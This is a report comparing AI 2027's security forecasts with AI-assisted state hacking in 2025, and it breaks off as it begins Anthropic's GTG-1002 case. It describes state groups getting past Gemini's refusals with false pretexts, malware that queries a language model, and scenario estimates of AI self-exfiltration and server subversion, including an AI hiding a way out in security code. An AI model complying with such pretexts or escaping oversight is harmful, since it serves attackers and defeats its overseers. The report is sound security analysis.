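# AI 2027's security predictions compared with the AI security incidents and state hacking of 2025 and 2026

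## What AI 2027 is and how an AI company's security is graded

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. It describes how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, at first a few months at a time and then month by month. The story follows two invented companies, the leading US developer OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain builds a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and uses each to speed up the research behind the next. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, and the theft leads the US government to get involved in OpenBrain. Late in 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

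Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the group's material to make it readable, announced the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to write the sequel to a scenario he had posted in 2021. By the group's own account, the earlier scenario got many things wrong, but Kokotajlo foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. For the sequel, the group wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

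Several research supplements accompany the AI 2027 story, and most of the security numbers are in one of them, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025). In it, Dean estimated how well the leading US and Chinese companies would protect their models, how good AI would become at hacking, and how likely an AI would be to seize control of the servers it runs on. He gave figures for six dates between December 2024 and December 2027. Some of them draw on anonymous polls of security professionals, one with 27 respondents and another with about ten, and Dean described many of his predictions as highly uncertain.

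The authors presented AI 2027 as one of many possible futures, made it concrete so that others could check it later, and compared their task to predicting the course of a third world war. In November 2025 they added a note to correct a common misreading of the title, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, while their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can give 2027 a higher probability than any other year and still think the event will probably come after 2027. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, although the story has one in March 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

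AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because for those years it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI in the story speeds up AI research and the trends bend upwards, and AI 2027 says the pace could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than it depicts. This affects any comparison made in December 2026, because the theft of Agent-2 falls in the less grounded period, while the state of company security in 2025 and 2026 falls in the more grounded one. Even the security forecast for those two years is less well grounded than that description suggests, since a company's security has no trend line to extend and Dean had to reason from what companies and governments would have an incentive to do.

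### Weights and secrets

A spy could want an AI company's model weights or its algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, saved as a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without the company. Algorithmic secrets are the company's knowledge of how to design the model, prepare its data and train it.

The case for guarding weights comes mainly from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) based on interviews with some thirty experts. Weights are the product of everything that went into a model, including the computing, which press and academic estimates put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Running a stolen copy is cheap by comparison, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) by RAND's estimate. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer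 it from the file. No company would be monitoring the thief's use of the model or blocking harmful requests.

Frontier model weights take up terabytes, which helps the defender, because a company can keep the file on a few servers, count the copies and watch what leaves the building. Size alone protects very little, since two terabytes spread evenly over sixty days come to about 3 megabits per second, less than a high-definition film stream needs. The protection comes from restricting and monitoring the data centre's outgoing connections, which Dean saw as the main difficulty in reaching the middle of RAND's scale.

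Secrets lack even that defence. Dean considered the most useful 10 kilobytes of new knowledge a company produces each month, perhaps four pages of plain text, and counted the loss of a single kilobyte, about a paragraph, as a successful theft. He put the difference in size between the two kinds of theft at around a million times, but his own figures, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes, make it two billion. An employee can memorise a paragraph, and Dean supposed that around 1,000 people at a leading company had broad access to such material. He thought bribing an office cleaner might be enough.

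RAND returned to the problem in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026). Based on consultation with 20 experts, the report found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism behind today's language models, for example, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The report lists 44 ways of stealing know-how, compared with 38 for weights in the 2024 report. The additions include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, and hiring away people who already have the knowledge. The experts judged that even amateurs could use several of the methods, because those methods depend on mistakes such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The main remedy the report proposes is compartmentalisation, which means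 that few people have all the information. This makes research harder, because people in a research company get ideas from one another.

Whether stealing a model's weights or its training methods does more damage depends on the thief. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they provide only one model, which becomes outdated. A stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so even a few months' worth of secrets is valuable. In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals secrets steadily over years and takes the weights in a single conspicuous theft.

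### Five attackers, five levels

RAND's scale sorts attackers' operations into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, by how much money, time and skill go into an operation. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the class with the same number.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
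| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, or strong groups making a low-priority attempt | SL2 |
| OC3 | About 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | About 100 in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
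| OC5 | About 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The strongest states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so the same state can appear in several rows. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. OC3 groups a criminal gang with a single unhappy researcher because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company at SL2 therefore has no reliable protection against its own staff, which RAND counted among the biggest risks at that level.

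RAND also listed the measures it would expect to see at each level. At SL2 the weights are kept on servers, never on laptops. At SL3 staff work with them through software that makes copying hard. SL4 calls for limits built into the hardware, because software can no longer be trusted against a state. SL5 calls for storing the weights on a completely isolated network. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was out of reach for anyone, and expected that a company would need help from the national security agencies to achieve it. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

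Dean adopted RAND's scale but defined its levels more strictly. He graded each company separately on weights and secrets, and defined a level as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker, allowing two months for a theft of weights. RAND's wording is looser. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later made the same split between weights and know-how, so a company can be at SL3 for one and SL2 for the other.

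A company with a 95% chance of stopping each attempt has only about a 36% chance of stopping all of 20 independent attempts. One successful break-in is therefore evidence, sometimes strong, that a company falls short of a security level, but it is not proof. A year without a break-in is even weaker evidence that the company meets the level, because attackers in that class may not have tried.

The scale also has no official examiner. RAND offered its lists for information and said that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In a separate study of how other dangerous industries, including nuclear power and chemicals, enforce security, RAND found that a working regime needs capable institutions, set requirements, verification and enforcement. The security levels supply only a draft of the requirements. A claim that an AI company is "at SL3" is therefore a judgement by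 the company or by an outsider with partial knowledge.

AI has since made that judgement harder. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project revisited the scenario's claim that OpenBrain would reach SL3 by mid-2026. The forecasters doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that level, because neither was secure against current AI agents. They were also unsure where such agents belong on RAND's scale, and they allowed that the companies might rate better on the security of their model weights alone. RAND measures attackers in people and months, but a single person directing many capable agents could do an OC3 team's work on an OC2 budget.

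### How anyone knows who did it

Many of the scenario's claims name a culprit. Working out who was behind an intrusion is called attribution. Investigators compare the intrusion with earlier ones, looking at the servers the attackers rented, the code they reused, the order of their steps, their working hours and their choice of victims. If enough of these match, an analyst can say that one group was behind several intrusions. Linking that group to a government is a further step and usually less certain, so careful publishers state how confident they are. Three kinds of publisher matter here, and each sees only part of the evidence. AI companies can see what a customer typed into their models and how the account was set up, but often not what happened inside the victim's network. Security firms can see the victim's machines, but they also sell protection against the threats they announce.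 Governments can intercept communications and compel records, but they may keep the evidence secret and time its disclosure for diplomatic reasons. A finding is much better supported when two publishers reach it from separate evidence than when many newspapers repeat one publisher's claim.

Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. RAND noted that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a reported theft is therefore weak evidence that none happened, and it is weakest for thefts by the most capable states.

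### Six verdicts

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that by the end of 2025 the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The later update put the figure at 70 to 90%. A speed multiplier works for quantities such as revenue or test scores, but not for events such as a theft, which either happened or did not, and the article on 2025 does not grade security levels. This report therefore grades the security claims with six labels, based on what was public by December 2026. The examples are about an invented forecaster who wrote about an invented bank in April 2025.

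| Verdict | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | It happened about when forecast | The forecaster expects the bank to close its last branch in mid-2026, and it does so that June |
| Early | It happened clearly before the forecast date | The forecaster expects software to approve the bank's loans by late 2026, and it starts in January |
| Late | It happened, but clearly after the forecast date | The forecaster expects the bank to abolish passwords by the end of 2025, and it does so the next August |
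| Missed | The date has passed, and outsiders could see that it did not happen | The forecaster expects a Tokyo office by June 2026, and in December the bank still has none |
| Not due | The forecast date lies after December 2026 | The forecaster expects a merger in March 2027 |
| Not observable | The date has passed, but no public evidence could settle the claim | The forecaster expects a rival to have a paid informant among the bank's staff by mid-2026, and nobody has caught one |

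When a forecast gives a number for a certain date, its label depends on when that number was actually reached. The distinction between "missed" and "not observable" needs the most care. If the bank did expose an informant, the last claim in the table would count as met, but a lack of evidence could not make it a miss. Claims about covert acts are therefore much easier to prove right than wrong.

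## April 2025: what the scenario forecast about theft, spies, hacking and loss of control

Some of the forecast's security claims are events in the story, and the rest are numbers in Dean's supplement. The events are dated by month or season, so anyone can check later whether they happened on time. Most of the numbers describe things outsiders cannot see, such as how many employees pass secrets to a foreign government, so the reasoning behind those estimates is as important as the values.

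The authors were more confident in some parts of the scenario than in others. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that on the large questions, such as when powerful AI would arrive and how far governments would get involved, they wrote down what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in specifics that they knew were individually unlikely. For the particular goals that the story's AIs develop, he recalled a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. The claim that China steals a leading American model should therefore be tested more strictly than the month given for the theft.

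### The story up to January 2027

In the story, hacking is the AI ability that most interests US officials. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argued that hacking would be one of the first AI skills to matter geopolitically, because AI was improving especially fast at writing code, hacking requires no laboratory or bomb-making chemicals, and the world has more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expected strong pressure on governments to step in once AI mastered hacking. He thought they would treat AI companies as strategic businesses, like uranium miners, but stop short of fully nationalising them.

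Alexander expected this pressure to hurt openly published models, unless their developers could guarantee that nobody could train them to hack. It would also hurt the people who want to pause AI, because the US would not want China's automated hackers to get ahead of its own. The one benefit he saw was that governments would have to face hard security questions about AI while the danger was still hacking, and might have rules in place by the time AI could help make biological weapons. He presented this as his own opinion, not necessarily the team's. He gave no date, but he expected the danger from hacking to come before the danger from biological weapons, and events could confirm or contradict that order.

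The story's security problems begin with Agent-1, which OpenBrain finishes in late 2025. Training it to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In early 2026 OpenBrain has about 3,000 employees and is at SL2, so it can withstand only low-priority attacks from capable groups. It is working towards SL3, and protection against states is "barely on the horizon". According to the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, about 5% of the staff, or around 150 people, work on security, but the company mostly stops them from adding measures that would slow down research. A theft would also do more damage than a year earlier, when the worst case was a leak of algorithmic secrets. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster, and China could speed up its own research by nearly as much if it stole the weights.

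By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached SL3. Around then, China's leader commits the country to AI and begins to merge its AI research into a single effort led by DeepCent, with a guarded development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence already steals algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain all the time, and it now steps up its plans to steal the weights. The planners think they can do it with their spies' help, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders decide to wait for a better model than Agent-1, at the risk that OpenBrain's defences become too strong.

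*AI 2027* forecasts that the Department of Defense will turn to OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research in late 2026. In the version first posted in April 2025, the department "quietly" begins to contract with OpenBrain directly. In the current text, it begins to scale up its contracting, "quietly but significantly". A contract signed well before late 2026 would make the original forecast early, while judging the current one requires knowing how much the contracts grew and when. The PDF edition specifies an Other Transaction Authority agreement, which lets the department avoid many of its usual purchasing rules. *AI 2027* expresses no confidence in that detail, but supposes that the department would announce the contract publicly without drawing attention to it, so outsiders can check the forecast.

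In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team tests Agent-2 and finds that if the model somehow got out of the company, it might be able to survive on its own by hacking into servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection. The tests don't cover whether it would try. OpenBrain decides not to release the model, and limits knowledge of its full abilities to a group of 200 researchers and 50 government officials. Several people in the group are spies, many of them unwilling and under pressure from China, for example through family members who still live there.

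### The theft and the retaliation

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to US officials. Agent-2 is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, which can find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President decides against it for now and adds security requirements to the company's defence contract.

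The new requirements come too late, because China's leaders now order the theft. An insider with administrator access helps the attackers, knowingly or not. The attackers split the weights into many pieces and send them out separately so that no single transfer stands out. The whole operation takes less than two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic immediately detects an unusual transfer and alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House.

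In the story, nobody doubts that a state is responsible, so the Americans skip the slow process of attribution and soon retaliate. The alert goes to OpenBrain's leaders and the White House, so a real theft that matched the story might stay hidden from the public. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it started too late and put its spies in the wrong places.

The President authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By then 40% of China's AI computing power is in the development zone, where DeepCent has cut outside connections and restricted what each employee can see. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running.

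The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. OpenBrain shuts most of its data centres' fast external connections, and by May 2027 it has reached SL4 for its weights. The government requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some who cannot get one. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing until August, when government wiretaps expose the leak. By then DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and advancing at half its pace, mainly because it has less computing power.

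### The forecast in numbers

Dean's figures follow the "race" ending and use his stricter version of RAND's levels, in which each level requires a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker. Fractions show progress towards the next level, so a company at 2.7 is still at level 2.

Cybench is a test of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. An AI has a hacking horizon of T if it can do half of the hacking tasks that take a top five-person team time T, at equal or lower cost. In partial subversion, an AI controls enough computers to run unmonitored work, and people either don't know or can't regain control without a shutdown. In full subversion, the AI also controls the switches, so people would have to physically alter the machines to stop it. Self-exfiltration means an AI copies itself to storage outside where its overseers meant it to stay.

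In each cell of the table, the first figure is for OpenBrain and the second is for DeepCent.

| Forecast | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level, weights | 2.7 / 1.2 | 3.3 / 3.4 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 4.3 / 4.6 | 5 / 5 |
| Security level, secrets | 2.0 / 0.8 | 2.4 / 1.5 | 3.3 / 2.7 | 3.9 / 4.4 | 5.0 / 4.8 |
| Employees with access to the most valuable secrets | 1,500 / 1,000 | 2,000 / 400 | 300 / 300 | 200 / 200 | 100 / 100 |
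| Compromised employees among them | 10 / 10 | 20 / 3 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Cybench score | 80% / 50% | 100% / 90% | none | none | none |
| Hacking horizon | 50 min / 12 min | 5 h / 2 h | 24 h / 10 h | 400 h / 100 h | 200,000 h / 4,000 h |
| Slowdown suffered through sabotage | <1% / <1% | 1% / 2% | 2% / 3% | 3% / 10% | 5% / 40% |
| Chance of partial subversion | <1% / <1% | 1% / <1% | 5% / 5% | 30% / 15% | 80% / 50% |
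| Chance of full subversion | <1% / <1% | <1% / <1% | 3% / 2% | 10% / 4% | 50% / 20% |
| Chance of self-exfiltration | <1% / <1% | <1% / <1% | 1% / 1% | 4% / 2% | 30% / 10% |

Only the first two columns cover dates that had arrived by December 2026, and the largest changes are in the other three. AI 2027 forecasts that OpenBrain's hacking horizon will grow sixfold during 2026 and 40,000-fold during 2027.

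### Security levels and spies

Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weight security in December 2024, because he assumed around 1,000 employees worked with the weights in their daily research. He thought a more established company such as Google might be at level 3. He saw little reason for American companies to improve their security in 2025, because DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, was close behind them, and broad access to the weights helped the American companies' researchers. He expected this to change in 2026, when models would start to speed up AI research noticeably. A six-month lead over China would then be worth protecting, because each gain would help produce the next.

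He gave China a different motive. DeepCent's weights security starts near zero because it publishes its models and has little to guard. That security rises quickly in 2026, to slightly above OpenBrain's, because the Chinese state is taking over and fears that the US will sabotage its AI project. DeepCent protects its secrets poorly until after the theft, since Chinese companies are behind and gain more from sharing ideas with one another than they lose through leaks.

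In the forecast for 2026, OpenBrain reaches security level 3 only for its weights. A straight line between the values for December 2025 and December 2026 gives 3.0 in mid-2026, which fits the story. Dean kept the security of OpenBrain's secrets at level 2 through the end of 2026 because he doubted that AI companies would change their offices and staff rules enough to stop an attacker with a million dollars from stealing a page of notes. A leak of research know-how in 2026 would agree with the forecast, while a theft of weights by a criminal gang would count against it.

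Dean estimated the number of compromised employees by multiplying headcount by a rate. He defined a compromised employee as someone with access to the most valuable secrets who is actively leaking them to the other side, as a spy or under pressure. He started with a rate of 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. He raised it to 1% for 2026 because he expected governments to take more interest in AI, which gives 20 compromised employees out of 2,000. The number falls to three by April 2027 almost entirely because headcount drops by 85% as OpenBrain automates research and restricts access. The calculation does not use known cases at AI companies, and the result is nearly impossible for outsiders to check.

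Dean also used two polls of people who attended AI security workshops. In the first, held in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of the 27 respondents (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model's weights from a US company before 2030, and two disagreed. Seventeen agreed that no company would achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen doubted that SL5 was possible within six months even if the government made AI security its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion on it.

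The 78% is the share of people polled who thought a theft likely, not the probability they gave it. Their deadline was almost three years after the theft in the story. The poll gives some support to the idea that a state will steal a model, but almost none to the February 2027 date. People at an AI security workshop may also worry about theft more than other security professionals do.

The second poll, in January 2025, had about ten participants. They gave a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month about a theft of weights in 2027. They gave a 33% chance that it would respond to the theft of a very capable model with an urgent effort to reach SL5 within six months, and a 42% chance that a computing cluster the size of OpenAI's planned Stargate would be at SL5 before 2028. Dean raised the 47% and 42% estimates, arguing that AI advances faster and the government gets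 more involved in his scenario than the participants might have assumed. He also allowed twelve months instead of six for the urgent effort. In the story, the government learns of the theft, responds and reaches SL5 in time, although the participants had given each of these less than even odds.

The same participants gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government picked the researchers to avoid this. They gave a 32% chance for a Chinese project. Dean used these answers to justify leaving one spy inside OpenBrain until August 2027, while China removes the last spy from its own project in May.

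### How a competition score became a hacking horizon

Dean based his forecast of hacking ability on test scores. He estimated that the best model inside an American company could solve 40% of Cybench in December 2024, and fitted an S-shaped curve, which benchmark scores often follow, to get 80% after one year and 100% after two. Under the forecast's conditions, the AI gets ten attempts at each task, learns after each one whether its answer was right, and must not cost more than the people it replaces. The forecast is for internal models, which Dean expected to be ahead of public ones, so a public model that reaches 80% by December 2025 is enough to confirm the forecast for that date, but lower public scores don't refute it.

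To turn a score into a horizon, Dean looked at how long the fastest team took to solve each task in the original competition. These times range from two minutes to 25 hours, so an AI that solves the whole test can do a 25-hour task. He then adjusted for two differences between competitions and real hacking. Competition tasks have a clear goal, so he assumed that an AI that solves nearly all competition tasks of a certain length would solve about half of real ones. Competition tasks also always have a solution, while a team attacking a real system might have to try about five equally long approaches before one works. He therefore divided the time by five, which reduced 25 hours to five hours.

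Dividing by five also explains an apparent conflict between Dean's forecast and the story. In the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, Agent-1 scores 85% on Cybench in early 2026 and matches a top human team on tasks that take four hours, but Dean's horizon for December 2025 is 50 minutes. Four hours divided by five is 48 minutes. But five is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Without the division, the horizon for December 2026 would be 25 hours, about what Dean forecast for April 2027.

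Cybench can't measure further progress once an AI has solved all its tasks, so Dean used another measure for 2027. He assumed that hacking ability would grow in line with how much AI speeds up AI research. He estimated that AI would double the speed of research in December 2026 and make it 1,000 times faster a year later. The hacking horizon then reaches 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work for a five-person team. No test result supports this part of the forecast, and the hacking figures for 2027 would be lower if AI speeds up research more slowly than Dean assumed.

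Dean also estimated how many top hackers an AI could replace. He multiplied the horizon by five, for the five people on the team, and divided by the 8 hours in a working day or the 200 in a working month. In April 2027, OpenBrain's AI can do as much in a day as 15 top hackers, but less in a month than one. By August it can do as much as 250 hackers in a day or ten in a month. These numbers are probably too high by his own definition, which requires an AI to be able to do 95% of a team's tasks to replace it. The horizon is based on tasks of which the AI can do only half, and Dean did not adjust for the difference.

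### Sabotage and loss of control

Dean expected little sabotage before 2026, and then only small attempts to corrupt the other side's training data. After the theft, both sides attack more aggressively. They try to stay hidden at first, because an unnoticed bug can delay a rival's research for months, but later care less about being caught. Dean measured the effect of sabotage as the share of AI's contribution to research speed that one side takes away from the other. Participants in his second poll thought an AI with about 23 times its rival's hacking horizon could add a month to its country's lead every three months. In December 2027, OpenBrain's horizon is 50 times DeepCent's, and Dean put the slowdown at 40%.

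One of the authors later described the balance of sabotage as underexplored. The author said the team had assumed that the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out, and that the story could change a good deal if attackers had the advantage, because both countries would then slow down. The table does not quite fit that assumption, since DeepCent suffers three times as much from sabotage as OpenBrain in August 2027 and eight times as much in December.

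The percentages for loss of control, such as the 1% for partial subversion in December 2026, are the chances that an AI would succeed if it tried. They do not estimate how likely it is to try. Dean again started from the second poll, whose participants judged that an AI would need a hacking horizon of about 271 days to take control of its own servers in an SL4 data centre, and about 303 days to copy itself out. He rounded both to a year, or roughly 3,000 working hours, which OpenBrain's AI reaches around October 2027 and DeepCent's around December. He then lowered the odds where security was stronger. DeepCent's AI of December 2027 would have had a 50% chance of copying itself out, but he cut this to 10% because the weights were by then at SL5. He did not go lower because an AI inside the data centre might notice mistakes that outsiders cannot see, or hide a way out in security code that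 people had asked it to write.

Dean defined partial subversion in two ways. In his summary, people need only be unaware of the AI's unmonitored work. In the body of the supplement, they must be unable to regain control without turning off the computers. An AI that secretly runs a few programs, and loses access as soon as someone notices, meets only the summary's definition. Both definitions concern the servers on which the AI is running. Dean gave no probability that an AI would break into another organisation's computers while its own weights stayed where they were.

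### Figures that do not agree

The AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error in its work. Its security figures contain several errors, most of them small.

Dean listed how fast a thief would have to move the weights to steal them within two months. His rates for the three dates in 2027 match the sizes of the models, but the two earlier rates are too low. He gave 1 terabyte a month for the 4-terabyte model of December 2025, which would take four months, and 2.5 terabytes a month for the 8-terabyte model of December 2026, which would take just over three. The correct rates are 2 and 4 terabytes a month. A company that used the published figures as its limit would be stricter than Dean's definition requires, so the mistake makes the security levels for those two years look harder to reach than they are.

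The model is also smaller in the story than in the supplement. In the current text, the file that China steals in February 2027 is about 3 terabytes, while the supplement lists the leading model at 8 terabytes in December 2026 and 10 in April 2027. The first version of *AI 2027* described a 2.5-terabyte file with five trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) at half precision, but the parameter count has since been removed. Half precision takes two bytes per number, so that file should have been 10 terabytes, as in the supplement. A file three times as large would take about three times as long to move, but the transfers in the story last only minutes, so the theft could probably still happen within two hours.

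The story and Dean's supplement conflict more seriously over the meaning of SL3. For Dean, reaching SL3 for weights mainly meant restricting the fast connections out of a data centre, which he expected companies to begin doing in 2026. In the story, OpenBrain has been at SL3 for more than six months when China steals Agent-2, but its data centre's connections are still fast enough for the weights to leave in a morning. OpenBrain closes them only after the theft. According to the PDF edition, this is a relatively quick fix that does little harm to research and brings OpenBrain to SL4. A real company in 2026 could therefore have met the story's standard for SL3 but not the supplement's. The story's SL4 is also unclear, since AI 2027 describes it as making a similar theft take more than three months, while Dean's definition uses two.

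Some of Dean's other figures conflict with his own explanations. His table puts OpenBrain's secrets at level 5 in December 2027, but he wrote that this would happen in 2028. In a note on sabotage, his August 2027 example has China slowing OpenBrain's research from 27.78 times the normal speed to 25. That is a 10% slowdown, but his table has 3% for OpenBrain and 10% for DeepCent. He also has DeepCent's AI replacing 15 top hackers for a day in April 2027, the same number as OpenBrain's, though his formula gives about six. All of these figures are for 2027, so they do not affect a comparison with 2025 and 2026.

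The number of spies also varies. The main text of *AI 2027* has "legions" of Chinese spies inside OpenBrain in January 2027, and a footnote in the PDF edition has several in the group that knows about Agent-2. Dean's figures are 20 compromised employees in December 2026 and three in April 2027. Only his figures are precise enough to test, though it may never be possible to test them.

### One theft or several

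A reader of the scenario thought it naive to assume that China could steal OpenBrain's model weights only once or twice, because in the story China has insiders at the company, knows a good deal about how it builds its models and can spend almost without limit. The reader added that China might not need the weights at all, because it could use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of OpenBrain's.

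An AI 2027 author replied that a second theft, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, was very plausible and that the choice had been a toss-up. The team settled on a single theft mainly because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly and easily make the next one much harder and slower to prepare, and because China was only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so another theft would gain it too little to be worthwhile.

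The first reason fits the pace of the scenario, in which Agent-3 appears in March 2027 and Agent-4 in September. If moving the weights takes more than three months, thieves who start in spring get a model that OpenBrain is about to replace. A larger Chinese operation could be faster, but US intelligence is confident that it would detect one in advance.

The second reason is weaker because in August 2027 OpenBrain's algorithmic research moves 25 times as fast as it would without AI, so a two-month lead is worth about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. China's leaders in the story do not regard the gap as small. Some want to try to steal the weights again, perhaps by getting people into a data centre, and others want to act against Taiwan, which makes most of the chips used in American AI.

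A commenter who had read the scenario before its release thought that China would probably have obtained more than Agent-2. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. If much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, a rival could copy a large part of that ability by distillation. The commenter also expected models to get smaller, which would weaken limits on outgoing data, because those limits work best on huge files. They guessed that China would have copied the later training of Agent-3 or Agent-4 and probably stolen the full weights again, although they considered a single theft possible.

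The objection about distillation shows a gap in the forecast. Dean's levels measure how well a company protects its weights and know-how, but a customer can train a model on the answers the company sells without taking either. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself but releases Agent-1 in early 2026. DeepCent could have started copying Agent-1 this way about a year before the theft, without a spy or a break-in, and OpenBrain's security level would have stayed the same.

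## 2025: the first state intrusion campaigns known to have used AI models

Government-backed hackers were already using commercial chatbots when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all published accounts of such misuse that year. OpenAI published its account in October, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, names several state-backed groups that used Gemini, Google's AI model, and describes what they wanted from it.

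Much of the hackers' use of AI was for office work. The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to write phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files, often posing as well-known think tanks. It also used Gemini to translate text and research Israel's defences. UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, used Gemini to write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. In August 2025 the Chinese group APT41 asked for help with the code of a program for controlling hacked computers. Another group with suspected links to China had obtained access tokens for cloud servers, a kind of system it did not know well, and asked Gemini about them.

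*FragBench* (2026), a study of attacks that hackers split into harmless-looking pieces, cites a Microsoft figure of 54% for phishing with AI, 4.5 times the rate it was compared with. Even so, Google thought that the groups were mostly doing familiar things faster, as it had found in January 2025. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's next update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covered the last three months of 2025 and again described gains in productivity.

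Gemini refused some of the requests, so the hackers invented innocent reasons for them. One group linked to China asked for weaknesses in a system it had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The group then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got a useful answer and kept using the excuse. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, posed as a student working on a final project. It also pasted in a script containing the address of its own control server and the encryption key. Google could see both, which helped it disrupt the group's campaign.

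Google also found malware that queried an AI model while running. In June 2025 it identified a program it named PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian government-backed group APT28 was using against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL was disguised as an image generator. In the background it queried a language model for commands to collect documents and information about the computer, ran whatever commands came back, and sent the results to the attackers. Google said this was the first time it had seen such malware in live operations, and Ukraine's computer emergency team reported the same program under another name. Of the five kinds of malware with AI features that Google listed for 2025, PROMPTSTEAL was the only one it tied to a government.

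PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen2.5-Coder, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. APT28 reached it through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, probably with stolen access tokens. Hugging Face could cancel the tokens, but the group could then have run the model on its own computers. Google could cut off a group's access to Gemini by closing its account, because Gemini can't be downloaded.

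By the autumn of 2025, state hackers were already known to use AI models. *FragBench* lists a nine-month campaign involving Vietnam, reported in August, whose operators used Anthropic's model, Claude. But in a campaign that Anthropic reported in November, Claude did most of the hacking.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that writes software and can run commands by itself. Over the next ten days its investigators closed the accounts involved as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. On 13 November the company published a full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter summary under the same title. In the summary, Anthropic said it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002.

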